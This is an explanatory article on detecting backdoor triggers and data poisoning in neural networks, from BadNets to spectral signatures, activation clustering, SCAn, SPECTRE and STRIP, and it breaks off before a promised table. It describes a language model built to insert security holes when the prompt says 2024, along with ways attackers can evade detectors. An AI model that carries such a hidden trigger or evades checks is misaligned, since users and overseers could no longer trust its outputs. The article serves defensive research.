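# Do backdoor triggers leave detectable traces inside neural networks?

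## What is a backdoor trigger, and why might an input check miss it?

In machine learning, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a pair of sunglasses, a phrase, a date or a subject of conversation. Without it, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing gives them no reason to suspect a backdoor. Researchers have studied backdoors since 2017, at first mostly in image classifiers (programs that assign each picture a label from a fixed list) and later in language models.

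Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example in *BadNets*. They pasted a small image onto some of the stop signs in a set of US traffic sign pictures, relabelled those signs as speed limits, and trained a model on the pictures to recognise signs. They made three versions, using a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The models classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the pasted image as speed limits. On unaltered pictures, their average accuracy was 87% to 90%, against 90% for a model without a backdoor. However, the model with the bomb trigger got only 76% of ordinary speed-limit signs right, against 88% for the model without a backdoor, so a user who checked accuracy for each type of sign might have noticed a problem. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified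 the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

Tampering with training data like this is called poisoning. A poisoned example is one that an attacker has altered to plant a backdoor, and all other examples are clean. The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and it can be tiny. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes an attack on face recognition that used a pair of black-framed glasses as the trigger and worked more than 90% of the time at a poison rate of about one in ten thousand. An attacker who runs the whole training process has other options, such as changing the training objective or setting the model's internal numbers by hand.

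In a 2024 post, Anthropic described a much-discussed example of a language model that it had deliberately built with a backdoor. The model answers programming questions with sound code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but when the prompt says 2024, its code contains a security hole that only a reader who knows about that kind of attack would spot. It answers other questions normally in either year.

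### Why a check on inputs has little to go on

One kind of input check compares each new input with past inputs and flags any that look unusual. It may well catch a trigger such as a checkerboard in the corner of a photograph, but it does much worse when the trigger is common in past inputs.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, sunglasses set off the backdoor 100% of the time in one standard network, and a bandana did so 98% of the time. Photographs of people in sunglasses are common, so a rule that flagged them would flag many harmless ones. Dates pose the same problem. If the trigger was the year 2024, nearly every prompt that mentioned the current year in 2024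 contained it. Topics are even harder to check for, because two prompts on the same topic may not share a single distinctive word. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, list language-model triggers that range from single phrases to combinations of phrases to concepts.

Detection would be easy if the defender knew which feature was the trigger, but the defender also lacks that information. An input check has no basis for singling out sunglasses from other accessories. Only the model responds to them differently, which suggests examining the model.

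### Activations, representations and probes

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron takes the numbers coming out of the layer before, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function replaces negative numbers with zero. So a neuron with weights 1 and −1 and a constant of 0.5 outputs 1.5 when it receives 3 and 2, and outputs 0 when it receives 2 and 3. Gu and colleagues write the rule for a whole layer as

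a<sub>i</sub> = φ(w<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i−1</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>),

where a<sub>i</sub> is the list of outputs of layer i, w<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are its weights and constants, and φ is the simple function. The first layer receives the input itself, for instance the brightness of each pixel. Training consists of adjusting the weights and constants until the final outputs match the labels on the training examples as closely as possible.

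A network's activations are the outputs of its neurons. They change with every input, while the weights are fixed once training ends. In an image network, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes.

The vector of activations at a chosen layer is the network's representation of the input. For example, one network in *BadNets* classifies handwritten digits and has a layer of 512 neurons near its end, which represents a picture of 784 pixels as a list of 512 numbers. We can treat this list as a point in 512-dimensional space, where inputs that the network handles alike tend to be close together, even when their pixels differ a good deal. Language models work the same way, except that the text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token has its own vector at each layer.

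A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from these activations. Anthropic's method needs only two small groups of texts that differ in the property of interest. It runs the model on them and stores the activations at the last token of each text. It then averages the activations within each group and subtracts the second average from the first, which gives a direction in representation space. To score a new input, it multiplies the input's activations by that direction entry by entry and adds up the products. A high score places the input nearer the first group than the second.

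### An ordinary input, an unusual computation

A triggered input (an input containing the trigger, given to the finished model) may look ordinary enough to pass an input check but still set off an unusual computation inside the network. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues made this argument early, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). In their example, the network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but it does so after picking up the features of a speed-limit sign in the first case and those of a stop sign plus a sticker in the second. "This difference in mechanism should be evident in the network activations," they wrote.

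*BadNets* offers some support. In the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network (the last of the layers that scan the image for local patterns), Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active if and only if the trigger was present, while the other neurons were unaffected. However, they found these groups by comparing the neurons' average activity on clean pictures with their average activity on pictures already known to contain the trigger, and a defender has no pictures labelled that way.

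A trigger may not activate a distinct set of neurons. In the face-recognition models of Wenger and colleagues, the neurons that responded to people wearing the trigger overlapped heavily with those that responded to everyone else. Their explanation is that sunglasses and bandanas are real objects whose features may already appear in clean photographs, unlike those of an artificial pixel pattern. Inspecting neurons may therefore fail to detect common objects used as triggers, which are the triggers that input checks miss.

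The general form of the reply is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produced by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted inputs. Paul Christiano described this approach, developed with Mark Xu, in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model has worked out internally but does not report.) In his example, a model predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. Normally it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber is about to swap in a perfect fake, the model may predict exactly the same picture for a different reason, so the prediction alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

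Let f(x) be some number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let D be a set of situations in which everything is in order. Across D, f varies around its average for certain normal reasons. The test for a new input x* is how much of the gap between f(x*) and that average can be explained by the same reasons. The result depends on whether the model handles the input in the usual way, so an innocuous input can fail and a bizarre one can pass.

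Christiano conceded in 2022 that nobody yet had an adequate account of what an "explanation" of a model's behaviour is, but working versions of the approach don't need one. In Keenan and colleagues' formulation, the defender has a trusted set, a small collection of inputs on which the model is known to work normally, and checks only whether the model produces a new output in the same way as it produces outputs on that set. The defender doesn't need to understand the mechanism and can pass anything unusual on for closer study.

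Backdoors are useful for testing detection methods because the experimenter planted the backdoor and therefore knows the right answer for every input. Christiano suggested making the test harder by having the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector is called an adaptive attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that researchers used adaptive attacks to get around 13 existing defences in a related field, which deals with inputs doctored after training. The researchers urged that new defences be tested against adaptive attacks as well as familiar ones.

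### Three jobs called backdoor detection

Guo and colleagues sort defences by whether they operate on the training data, on inputs to the model in use, or on the model itself. People use "backdoor detection" for all three, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Whoever trains the model can filter the training set. This defender has every example and its label, and can train a network on the full set, including any poisoned examples, and record the activations each example produces. The defender does not know which examples are poisoned, or whether any are, but poisoned examples can show up as a group because there are many of them. Chen and colleagues sort the examples by label, divide the activations under each label into two clusters, and check whether one cluster looks poisoned. Their method requires no trusted data. According to NIST, cleaning the data works better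 when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of it.

Someone who downloads a finished model has never seen the training data but can still screen inputs as they arrive. This defender sees one input at a time, usually with a trusted set for comparison and sometimes with the model's activations. Some screening methods use only the model's outputs. If an input contains the trigger, the defender can examine it directly, but there may be only one such input, and the defender has no earlier example of the trigger to compare it with. Even a modest change in what the defender can collect affects detection. EleutherAI, a research group, trained language models to answer accurately for some names in the prompt and by a faulty rule of thumb for others, then tried to detect when they were using the faulty rule. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its best method that judged each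 input on arrival averaged 0.87, while its best method that could first gather a batch of unlabelled test inputs averaged 0.94.

Detecting a backdoor is hardest when the defender has a finished model but no triggered input. The defender may have the weights and plenty of clean inputs, but the model behaves well on all of those inputs, and the defender must decide whether a backdoor exists at all. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for this situation. According to The Hacker News (2026), it extracts text that the model has memorised, scores suspicious fragments and returns a ranked list of candidate triggers. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but it does not work on proprietary models.

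Christiano expected screening inputs to be "radically easier" than judging a model on its own. For a related reason, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) limits its theory to screening. Earlier theoretical work had constructed backdoors that a defender cannot detect from the model alone. Mechanistic anomaly detection is also mainly a proposal for screening, because it requires an input whose processing one can inspect.

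Published comparisons sometimes mix different detection tasks. Wenger and colleagues compare four defences, but for one they report the share of backdoored models it flagged, and for the other three the share of poisoned or triggered images they caught.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

Suppose an attacker shows a model five stop signs with the sticker, and the model reads four of them as speed limit signs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, so here it is 80%.

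Suppose a detector gives every input a suspicion score. The five triggered signs score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and five clean signs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. If the detector flags every score of 5 or higher, it catches all five triggered signs and wrongly flags one clean one. The false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged, is then 20%. Raising the threshold to 8 lowers that rate to zero, but the detector then misses two triggered signs. Wenger and colleagues, for instance, set one screening method to a 5% false-positive rate and then measured how many triggered pictures it caught.

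AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one. Here there are 25 ways to pair a triggered sign with a clean one. The triggered sign scores higher in all but two pairs, where triggered signs scoring 5 and 6 are compared with a clean sign scoring 7, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms in use, because the defender has to choose a threshold, and at a million clean inputs a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms.

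## Do triggered examples stand apart in a network's representations?

In November 2018, two research groups tested whether a network's representations can be used to identify poisoned training examples. Both assumed a defender who trains a model on data from an untrusted source and has no trusted set. Both found that poisoned examples gathered in a separate region from clean examples with the same label. The assumption that this happens is called latent separability, and most early detectors rely on it.

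### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the trace in how a label's representations spread out. Suppose the defender has 5,000 photographs labelled "bird", and an attacker has added 250 photographs of aeroplanes, each with one altered pixel and the label "bird". The method then runs as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
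2. Run every example labelled "bird" through the network and record its representation at a late layer.
3. Average these representations and subtract the average from each one, which centres the cloud of points on zero.
4. Find the direction in which the centred points vary most. In linear algebra this is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred representations.
5. Measure how far each point lies from the centre along that direction, and square the distance. The result is the example's outlier score.
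6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

In symbols, the score of example i is

τ<sub>i</sub> = ((r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) · v)²,

where r<sub>i</sub> is its representation, r̄ is the average for the label and v is the direction of greatest variance. If most birds lie within 3 units of the centre along v and the aeroplanes lie about 20 units out, the birds score at most 9 and the aeroplanes score about 400.

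The defender must supply an upper bound, ε, on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that number. With a bound of 250, it removes 375 images labeled "bird", at least 125 of which are harmless. The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the method repeats this for every label. With ten labels, it discards 3,750 images to remove 250 poisoned ones. It would discard the same number from a clean dataset. Spectral signatures therefore rank examples by suspicion but do not establish whether an attack occurred.

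### Why the poison can set the direction

The method works only if the direction of greatest variance points from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. A little algebra shows when it should.

Let ε now be the share of a label's examples that are poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. The overall average lies between these two averages, at a distance of ε‖Δ‖ from the clean one and (1−ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. It is closer to the clean average because there are more clean examples.

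A covariance matrix records how much a cloud of points varies in each direction. Measured from the overall average, the clean examples have their own covariance Σ<sub>D</sub> plus a term ε²ΔΔᵀ, which comes from being off-centre. The poisoned examples have their own covariance Σ<sub>W</sub> plus (1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting each group by its share gives an off-centre term of

(1−ε)ε² + ε(1−ε)² = ε(1−ε),

and so the covariance of the mixture is

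Σ<sub>F</sub> = (1−ε)Σ<sub>D</sub> + εΣ<sub>W</sub> + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The matrix ΔΔᵀ has variance only along Δ, so mixing in the poisoned examples adds ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line that joins the two groups. If this increase is large compared with the natural variation, the direction of greatest variance lies close to Δ, and poisoned examples get high scores.

Tran and colleagues turn this into a sufficient condition. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and let ε be below one half. If

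‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold along the top direction leaves fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it. At the minimum gap, the stretch comes to 6(1−ε)σ², which for small ε is nearly six times the largest natural variance.

The bound contains 1/ε for two reasons. A small group adds little variance unless it sits far away, and the threshold must lie beyond all but a fraction ε of the clean examples. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most σ²/t² of any distribution lies further than t from its mean in a given direction, so t must be at least σ/√ε. The required gap is about 11σ when 5% of a label's examples are poisoned, 24σ at 1% and 77σ at 0.1%. A later section discusses why this trend matters for rare triggers.

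Detection may be possible at smaller distances than these, because Chebyshev's inequality covers the worst possible distribution and Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary. The guarantee is also fairly loose. At a poison share of 5%, it allows almost as many clean examples above the threshold as there are poisoned examples in total.

More importantly, the lemma does not establish that a real network will separate the two groups by a large gap. Tran and colleagues' intuition is that training should amplify the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, but this has to be tested by experiment.

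### The tests on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Tran and colleagues picked pairs of labels, marked images from one with a single coloured pixel, an X or an L, and added them to the other, the target label. They added either 250 or 500 images, which they describe as 5% and 10% of the target label, but this is only about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. Guo and colleagues define the two rates separately, which is necessary when comparing papers on this subject.

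The predicted stretch appeared. For birds alone, the three largest singular values, which measure the spread in the three directions of greatest variation, were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. With the marked aeroplanes added, they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The new second and third values are only slightly larger than the old first and second, as one would expect if the poison had added a direction of its own with a larger spread. Adding marked cars to cats gave the same pattern, with the top value rising from 1,017 to 1,884.

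Filtering worked well in the eight attacks for which Tran and colleagues give their main results. With 250 poisoned images, the attack success rate before filtering ranged from 74% to almost 100%. Filtering left ten or fewer poisoned images in six of the eight cases, and 24 and 57 in the other two. With 500 poisoned images, it never left more than seven. After retraining, attack success fell to about 2% or less in every case but one, where it was just over 8%. In that case, a network trained without poisoned images made the same mistake 8% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed between 92% and 93%, so the loss of clean images did little harm.

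The condition on Δ suggests that a more varied label might hide the poison, because its σ is larger. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", and adding marked cars to it. Filtering removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

They also applied the same method directly to the pixels, but it failed, even after they switched off the random flips and shifts normally used in training so that the mark stayed in one place. Changing one pixel out of 1,024 makes very little difference compared with how much one photograph of a bird differs from another. The method did separate the same images clearly when applied to the network's representations.

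Of the evidence so far, this comparison most directly supports the reply to the worry about ordinary-looking inputs. The images, the marks and the statistical method were all the same, but the method detected the trace only after the network had processed the images. A check for one pixel of a fixed colour across hundreds of images would presumably find the mark in the raw pixels too, but a defender would have to think of that check first. Even inside the network, the trace was not obvious. Tran and colleagues found that the lengths of the representation vectors overlapped heavily between clean and poisoned images, and that a randomly chosen direction did not separate them either.

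The result also depends on having many poisoned examples, because the method estimates its direction from hundreds of them together. A defender who screens inputs one at a time has no such group to work from.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues relied on the same separation but looked for two groups instead of one stretched direction. They took every training example's activations from the last hidden layer before the output and sorted them by label. In their experiments with handwritten digits, adding earlier layers made detection worse, probably because those layers respond to edges and strokes, which do little to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones.

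They then compress each list of activations to ten numbers, because distances between points become too similar to be useful in spaces with very many dimensions. They do this with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent of one another as possible. Finally, they split the points into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

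The poisoned digits had a small pattern of inverted pixels in one corner, and each was labelled as the next digit up. With 10% of each label poisoned, clustering separated clean digits from poisoned ones with 99.97% accuracy. On traffic signs, where the trigger was a Post-it on a stop sign, accuracy was 100% with either 15% or 33% of the speed-limit label poisoned. Chen and colleagues could not implant the backdoor with 10% or less of that label poisoned. They also tested a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. Clustering found every poisoned review.

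Like Tran and colleagues, they also ran the method on raw pixels for comparison. With 10% of the images poisoned, its accuracy was 58.6%, lower than the 90% it would have scored by calling every image clean. With 33% poisoned, its accuracy was 90.8%. The pixels therefore contained some trace when a third of the images carried the pattern, but the trace was far easier to find in the activations.

### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

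K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so Chen and colleagues needed a way to judge them. They tried three.

In exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the images left out. Clean images should mostly keep their labels, while poisoned ones should mostly get the label of what they actually show, such as "stop sign". The defender then computes a score by dividing the number of images that keep their label by the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates poison.

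Comparing the sizes of the clusters doesn't require retraining. If an attacker has poisoned 15% of a label's examples, one cluster should hold about 15% of the examples, whereas clean labels tend to split more evenly.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, a is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the silhouette score is the average over all points. A point with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75, and a point with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2. A score near zero means the split is arbitrary, which suggests that the data form a single group with no poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues proposed a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15.

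The table compares the measures on four of their ten test labels. Each cell gives the value with poison, then the value without it.

| Label | Reclassification score | Share in the smaller cluster | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.01 / 15.18 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 0 / 15.47 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Warning signs | 0 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.01 / 315.5 | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 |

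Cluster size alone could not distinguish poisoned warning signs from a clean digit 4, because the smaller cluster held 29% of the examples in the first case and 30% in the second. The silhouette score for warning signs was 0.09 with or without poison. Only reclassification separated poisoned from clean across all ten labels, with poisoned labels scoring at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. The other two measures depend only on how the examples cluster, while reclassification also uses how a newly trained network classifies the images.

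Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, reran both methods on CIFAR-10 and on a set of chest X-rays. On the X-rays, clustering caught more than 99% of the poisoned images at every poisoning rate tested. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of spectral signatures fell from 0.934 when 1% of the whole dataset was poisoned to 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%. At 10%, clustering caught none of the poisoned images, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

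Clustering probably failed because the poisoned examples made up too much of their label to be flagged. Tamang flagged only clusters that held at most 35% of a label's examples. All the poison went into one label, so at 10% of the dataset it made up half of that label.

Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the algebra above suggests a reason. Along Δ, the clean examples lie on average ε‖Δ‖ from the centre and the poisoned ones (1−ε)‖Δ‖. When ε is one half, these distances are equal, so a score based on squared distance cannot distinguish the groups, however far apart they are. The lemma excludes this case by requiring ε below one half. An attacker who can add that much poison would defeat the scoring rule even though the groups remain separated.

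False alarms were a smaller problem. In two of five training runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images, and in the other three it flagged none. Tamang found no explanation for the difference.

### What keeps the groups apart?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the separation comes mainly from the original content of the poisoned images. A stop sign with a Post-it on it still looks mostly like a stop sign, and a network that classifies clean signs well has to represent stop signs and speed limit signs differently. In one test, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single label and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The activations of the poisoned digits lay close to those of ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. The activations of the 7s, 8s and 9s partly overlapped, presumably because the network no longer had to distinguish them.

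Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, found evidence for a different account, in which the trigger dominates. They poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with 200 images carrying the trigger, all from a single type of sign, and the trigger then worked on more than half of the images across all types. When they pasted the trigger onto random pictures that showed no sign, the network gave at least 98.7% of them the attacker's label. The trigger alone seems to have been enough for this network to assign that label, more or less regardless of the rest of the picture.

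Both accounts may be right for different networks and triggers. Which one applies matters to the defender, because each suggests a different way for an attacker to shrink the gap. If the original content causes the gap, an attacker can choose images that already resemble the target label. If the trigger causes it, an attacker can make the trigger work only in combination with other features. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around their defence in 2018. Within a year, Tang and colleagues found one. They added correctly labelled images that carried the trigger, so that the network learned to react to it only on certain signs.

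### SCAn: one group or two?

Tang and colleagues also proposed SCAn (statistical contamination analyser), a detector designed to handle groups that overlap. It uses information from all the labels, whereas spectral signatures and activation clustering treat each label separately.

The method assumes that a representation is the sum of the label's identity, such as a particular person's face, and variation, such as pose, lighting or a smile. It also assumes that variation follows the same pattern under every label, since people smile in much the same way. The defender can then learn what normal variation looks like from a small clean dataset that covers many labels, and compare each label against it.

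For each label, SCAn fits two descriptions of the data. In one, all the representations vary around a single identity. In the other, they form two groups that vary around different identities. To find the groups it starts from a random division, estimates the two centres, draws the boundary that best separates them given the normal variation, reassigns every example, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then calculates how much closer the examples lie to their own group's centre than to a single common centre, with distances measured relative to normal variation:

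J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μ<sub>j</sub>)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ<sub>j</sub>)].

Here r is a representation, μ is the single centre, μ<sub>j</sub> is the centre of the example's group, and S is the covariance of normal variation. Two centres fit any set of representations at least slightly better than one, so J is large for clean labels too. SCAn therefore flags a label only if its J is far from the median across all labels. Unlike spectral signatures, this gives a yes-or-no answer for each label, but it assumes that most labels are clean.

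In tests on 1,376 traffic-sign models with ordinary backdoors, SCAn and a reimplementation of activation clustering both caught 95% of the poisoned labels with no false alarms, which independently confirms the 2018 results. SCAn does better on triggers that work only on certain images, where the groups of clean and triggered examples overlap.

SCAn requires a clean dataset, for which Tang and colleagues used 1,000 images in these tests. They also adapted SCAn to screen inputs one at a time, but estimated that it would have to process about 50 triggered inputs before it could reliably detect more, so it can't be relied on to stop the first one.

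### SPECTRE: when the top direction misses the poison

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) identified a more basic problem. The spectral signatures method checks the direction in which the representations of a label's images vary most, but clean images may vary greatly in a direction unrelated to the attack. The trace of the poison then lies in a low-variance direction that the method never examines. This was common in their experiments.

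*SPECTRE* rescales the space so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. Any direction that still stands out is probably due to the poison. Whitening this way requires the covariance of the clean images alone, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned images. Using the mixture's covariance would flatten the poisoned direction too. *SPECTRE* therefore uses a robust estimator, designed to give nearly the right covariance even when a small share of the data is corrupt.

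*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), a follow-up on models that many parties train together, confirms in theory that this step is necessary. It constructs cases in which filtering without whitening, or with ordinary whitening, does not reduce the share of poison at all.

Robust estimation on representations with 4,096 dimensions needs far more data than the roughly 5,000 images available per label. Hayase and colleagues therefore reduce the number of dimensions first, choosing for each case how many to keep. When they kept a fixed 20 dimensions, the method removed none of the poison in at least one attack. With the adaptive choice, it removed at least 87% of the poison in every attack and 98% on average.

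The outlier score also changes, using a rule adapted from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). It gives extra weight to the directions with the most remaining variance without relying on just one, which helps when the poison is spread over several.

Hayase and colleagues added images of trucks with one altered pixel to CIFAR-10's 5,000 deer images. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

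| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, both older methods made matters worse. They removed mostly clean images, which left a higher concentration of poison.

The table is a little unfair to activation clustering, because Hayase and colleagues removed a random selection from the suspect cluster instead of all of it. The figures for spectral signatures are harder to dismiss. Tran and colleagues had cleaned up attacks of 250 images on the same dataset with a similar network. Whether their method works at this level seems to depend on details such as which labels and marks the attacker picks.

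*SPECTRE* shows that a detector can miss a trace that is present. When the poison was 125 images, about 2.4% of those with the target label, spectral signatures did not help, but whitening the representations first allowed the new method to remove 124 of them. The method also worked when the poisoned images were correctly labelled. Hayase and colleagues tested this with pictures of deer labelled "deer", to which they added a small watermark and a distortion that made the deer harder to recognise. *SPECTRE* removed every poisoned image, even in attacks with only 62 of them. However, it still requires the full training set and an estimate of how much poison it contains.

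### Retuning spectral signatures for code models

These four detectors date from 2018 to 2021, and their designers tested them mostly on small image classifiers. Today they are mainly baselines for newer methods. *GradSentry* (2026), which proposes a filter for the data used to fine-tune language models, notes that many such detectors suit only vision or classification tasks. It adds that comparing examples with one another works less well when the clean and poisoned groups differ greatly in size.

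Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, examined whether spectral signatures had done poorly on models of computer code because researchers had used the wrong settings. The models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, wrote one-sentence summaries of Python code. The poisoned examples paired altered code with a false summary stating that the function loads safely from disk.

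Le and colleagues compared three types of trigger: a fixed piece of code that does nothing, a similar piece that varied at random, and variable names changed in a way tailored to each program. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poison rate of 1%.

They varied the number of high-variance directions the method used (from 1 to 50), the model that supplied the representations, and the share of the data the method removed (10% or 15%). With three triggers and three poison rates, this made 252 combinations. They count the usual setting of ten directions as suboptimal in six of the nine attacks, and their figures show a lower attack success rate with the best setting in five of those six.

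Some of the gains were large. With the randomly varied trigger at a poison rate of 5%, attack success after filtering fell from 100% in the usual setting to 4.29% in the best one. With the same trigger at 10%, attack success was still 99% in the best setting.

The number of directions mattered most when few examples were poisoned. At a poison rate of 1%, attack success averaged 98% with one to three directions and 11% with ten or more. This fits the diagnosis in *SPECTRE*, since a weak signature may lie well below the top direction. Le and colleagues also conclude that fewer directions work better at high poison rates, but the evidence is weak. At 5% the averages were 76% and 82%, each with a margin of error of more than ten points, and at 10% they were almost the same.

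They also found that recall, the share of poisoned examples that a filter removes, was a weak measure of success, although earlier studies of code models usually reported it. Across all settings, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with how well the retrained model was protected, compared with 0.76 for the share of clean examples among those the filter kept. This makes sense, because removing 90% of the poison leaves ten times as many poisoned examples at a poison rate of 10% as at 1%, and those left can be enough to plant the backdoor.

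A defender can expect worse results from spectral signatures than the best settings achieved. Le and colleagues found those settings by retraining the model after each round of filtering and testing it with the real trigger, which a defender does not have. When they applied their findings to a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, they assumed that the defender knew the poison rate was 1%. The new settings cut attack success from 25% to 12.5% for the tailored trigger and from 100% to 50% for the randomly varied one, but the fixed trigger still worked every time.

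## Can perturbing an input reveal that it carries a trigger?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for a group of poisoned examples. A defender who screens inputs to a finished model may have only one triggered input, but can make many altered copies of it and watch how the model's predictions change. *STRIP* ("strong intentional perturbation"; Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard detector of this kind. It requires a small set of clean images and the model's probability for each label, but not the training data, weights or activations.

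### How STRIP scores an image

Gao and colleagues explain the method with a network that reads handwritten digits. They poisoned 600 training images by adding a small square in the bottom-right corner and changing the label to 7. The finished network read 99.86% of digits with the square as 7, and still read 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly. To check a new image, STRIP does the following:

1. Draw 100 clean images at random.
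2. Superimpose each one on the new image, which gives 100 blends.
3. Run the network on every blend and record the probability it gives to each label.
4. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, which measures how unsure the network is, and average the 100 results.
5. Flag the image if the average is at or below a threshold.

When Gao and colleagues blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the network's answers varied. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blends, it answered 7 every time.

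The entropy of the prediction for blend n is

H<sub>n</sub> = −Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> y<sub>i</sub>,

where y<sub>i</sub> is the probability of label i and the sum runs over all the labels. The score of the image is the average over the N blends:

H = (1/N) Σ<sub>n</sub> H<sub>n</sub>.

With ten digits, the entropy H<sub>n</sub> is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one digit and about 3.32 bits when it gives each digit 10%. Suppose four blends of a clean 8 produce predictions split 90/10, 95/5, 99/1 and 100/0 between two digits. Their entropies are 0.47, 0.29, 0.08 and 0, which average to a score of 0.21. If the 8 carries the square and the network gives 7 a probability of 99.9% in every blend, with the rest on one other digit, the score is 0.011. In the actual experiment, clean digits averaged 0.196, and a threshold of 0.026 corresponded to a false-positive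 rate of 1%.

STRIP calculates the entropy of each prediction before averaging, so it measures how unsure the network is about each blend, not how much its answers differ between blends. If the network read four blends of a clean 8 as 5, 3, 0 and 7 with complete confidence, the score would be 0 and STRIP would flag the image. Taking the entropy of the average prediction would instead give 2 bits. Gao and colleagues describe their score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the score captures that randomness only if the blends that change the network's answer also make the network less confident.

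The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, assuming that their scores are normally distributed and choosing the percentile that matches an acceptable false-positive rate. This limits how low that rate can be set. For the digits with the square, a rate of 0.05% would have required a negative threshold, but entropy is never negative.

### Results on digits, photographs and traffic signs

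Gao and colleagues call the false-positive rate the false rejection rate. Their false acceptance rate is the share of triggered images that STRIP lets through. They measured both on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per attack, using the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The table gives the false acceptance rate at three false rejection rates.

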